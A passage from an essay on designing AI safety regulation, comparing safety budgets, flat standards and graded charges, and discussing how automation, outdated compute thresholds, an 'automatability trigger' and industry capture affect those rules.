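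The best budget rises when costs fall because another unit of safety is still worth 12. But if the regulator only wants every developer to reach a threshold of 8, the high-cost developer now needs to spend 32 instead of 64. Leaving the budget at 64 would force it to buy safety beyond the threshold or waste the money. A fixed budget can therefore become too small or too large, depending on the regulator's goal.

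Automation will reduce some costs more than others. O'Keefe and Frazier expect work at a computer to become cheaper, but not the physical protection of data centers. Some tests also depend on human judgment, and software cannot shorten a compulsory six-month wait. If $30 million of a $50 million program became 90 percent cheaper, the total would fall to $23 million, of which $20 million would be for work that people still had to do. A regulator could set a budget in money for that work and specify the automated part as a list of tests, which developers would have to run however cheap they became.

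The thresholds that decide who is covered also go out of date. When policymakers proposed a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in 2023, training a model of that size cost roughly $100 million. As computing becomes cheaper, smaller companies will reach the same threshold. To avoid this, SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, also set a minimum training cost for a model to be covered.

O'Keefe and Frazier suggest postponing some rules until compliance is cheap. In their sample law, the requirements begin one month after the Secretary of Commerce decides that an automated tool can tell which models the law covers. The tool must have false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1 percent each, cost at most $10,000 per model, and be available to every covered company on fair terms. They call this condition an *automatability trigger* and expect it to encourage companies to develop such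 tools.

Delaying the rules until evaluation tools exist would protect small developers from large bills, but O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous abilities may arrive before the tools do, in which case the law would start too late. The delay could also discourage the companies best placed to build the tools, because a frontier developer that expected the law to be a burden would gain by keeping a good evaluation system to itself. For catastrophic risks, it would be safer to add a date on which the rules begin even if no tool exists.

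### When the industry influences the regulator

Developers will lobby over whatever number the regulator has to choose. Guerreiro and colleagues name capture, in which dominant firms shape the rules to serve themselves, as a significant risk, but they leave it out of their model. The example can still show how much damage a weakened rule would do. Halving the budget does the least damage, reducing the average net gain from 52.5 to 48.0. Halving the standard reduces it from 48 to 36, and halving the price in the graded charge reduces it from 54 to 40.5.

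The charge's baseline is a second number open to dispute. Lowering it by one unit gives every developer another 12 without changing anyone's safety level, so the public would see no sign of the change in the test results. Ofgem did something similar when it moved the break-even point of its menu. Under a budget, the regulator can make a concession that is also hard to notice by expanding the list of work that counts as testing.

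Companies sometimes support stricter rules that would hurt their rivals more. Raising the flat standard from 8 to 10 would cost the low-cost developer 18 and the high-cost developer 36, so the low-cost developer might support the change in the hope of driving the other out. Raising a flat budget costs both developers the same amount, so it is less useful for driving out rivals with higher safety costs.

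Who sets each number also matters. Weitzman imagined an agency that controls prices and a legislature that controls quantities, and warned that the agency, although more flexible, might give in more easily to special interests. A legislature could therefore write the minimum safety level and the baseline formula into law, and leave the agency to update the tests.

Approval after a limited release gives the agency the most discretion, and a single decision could be worth billions of dollars to one company. The automatability trigger has a similar weakness, because the law doesn't take effect until one official declares a tool good enough. Requiring the agency to publish the test results and its reasons before each decision would not prevent capture, but outsiders could see when it had approved a system that did badly in testing.
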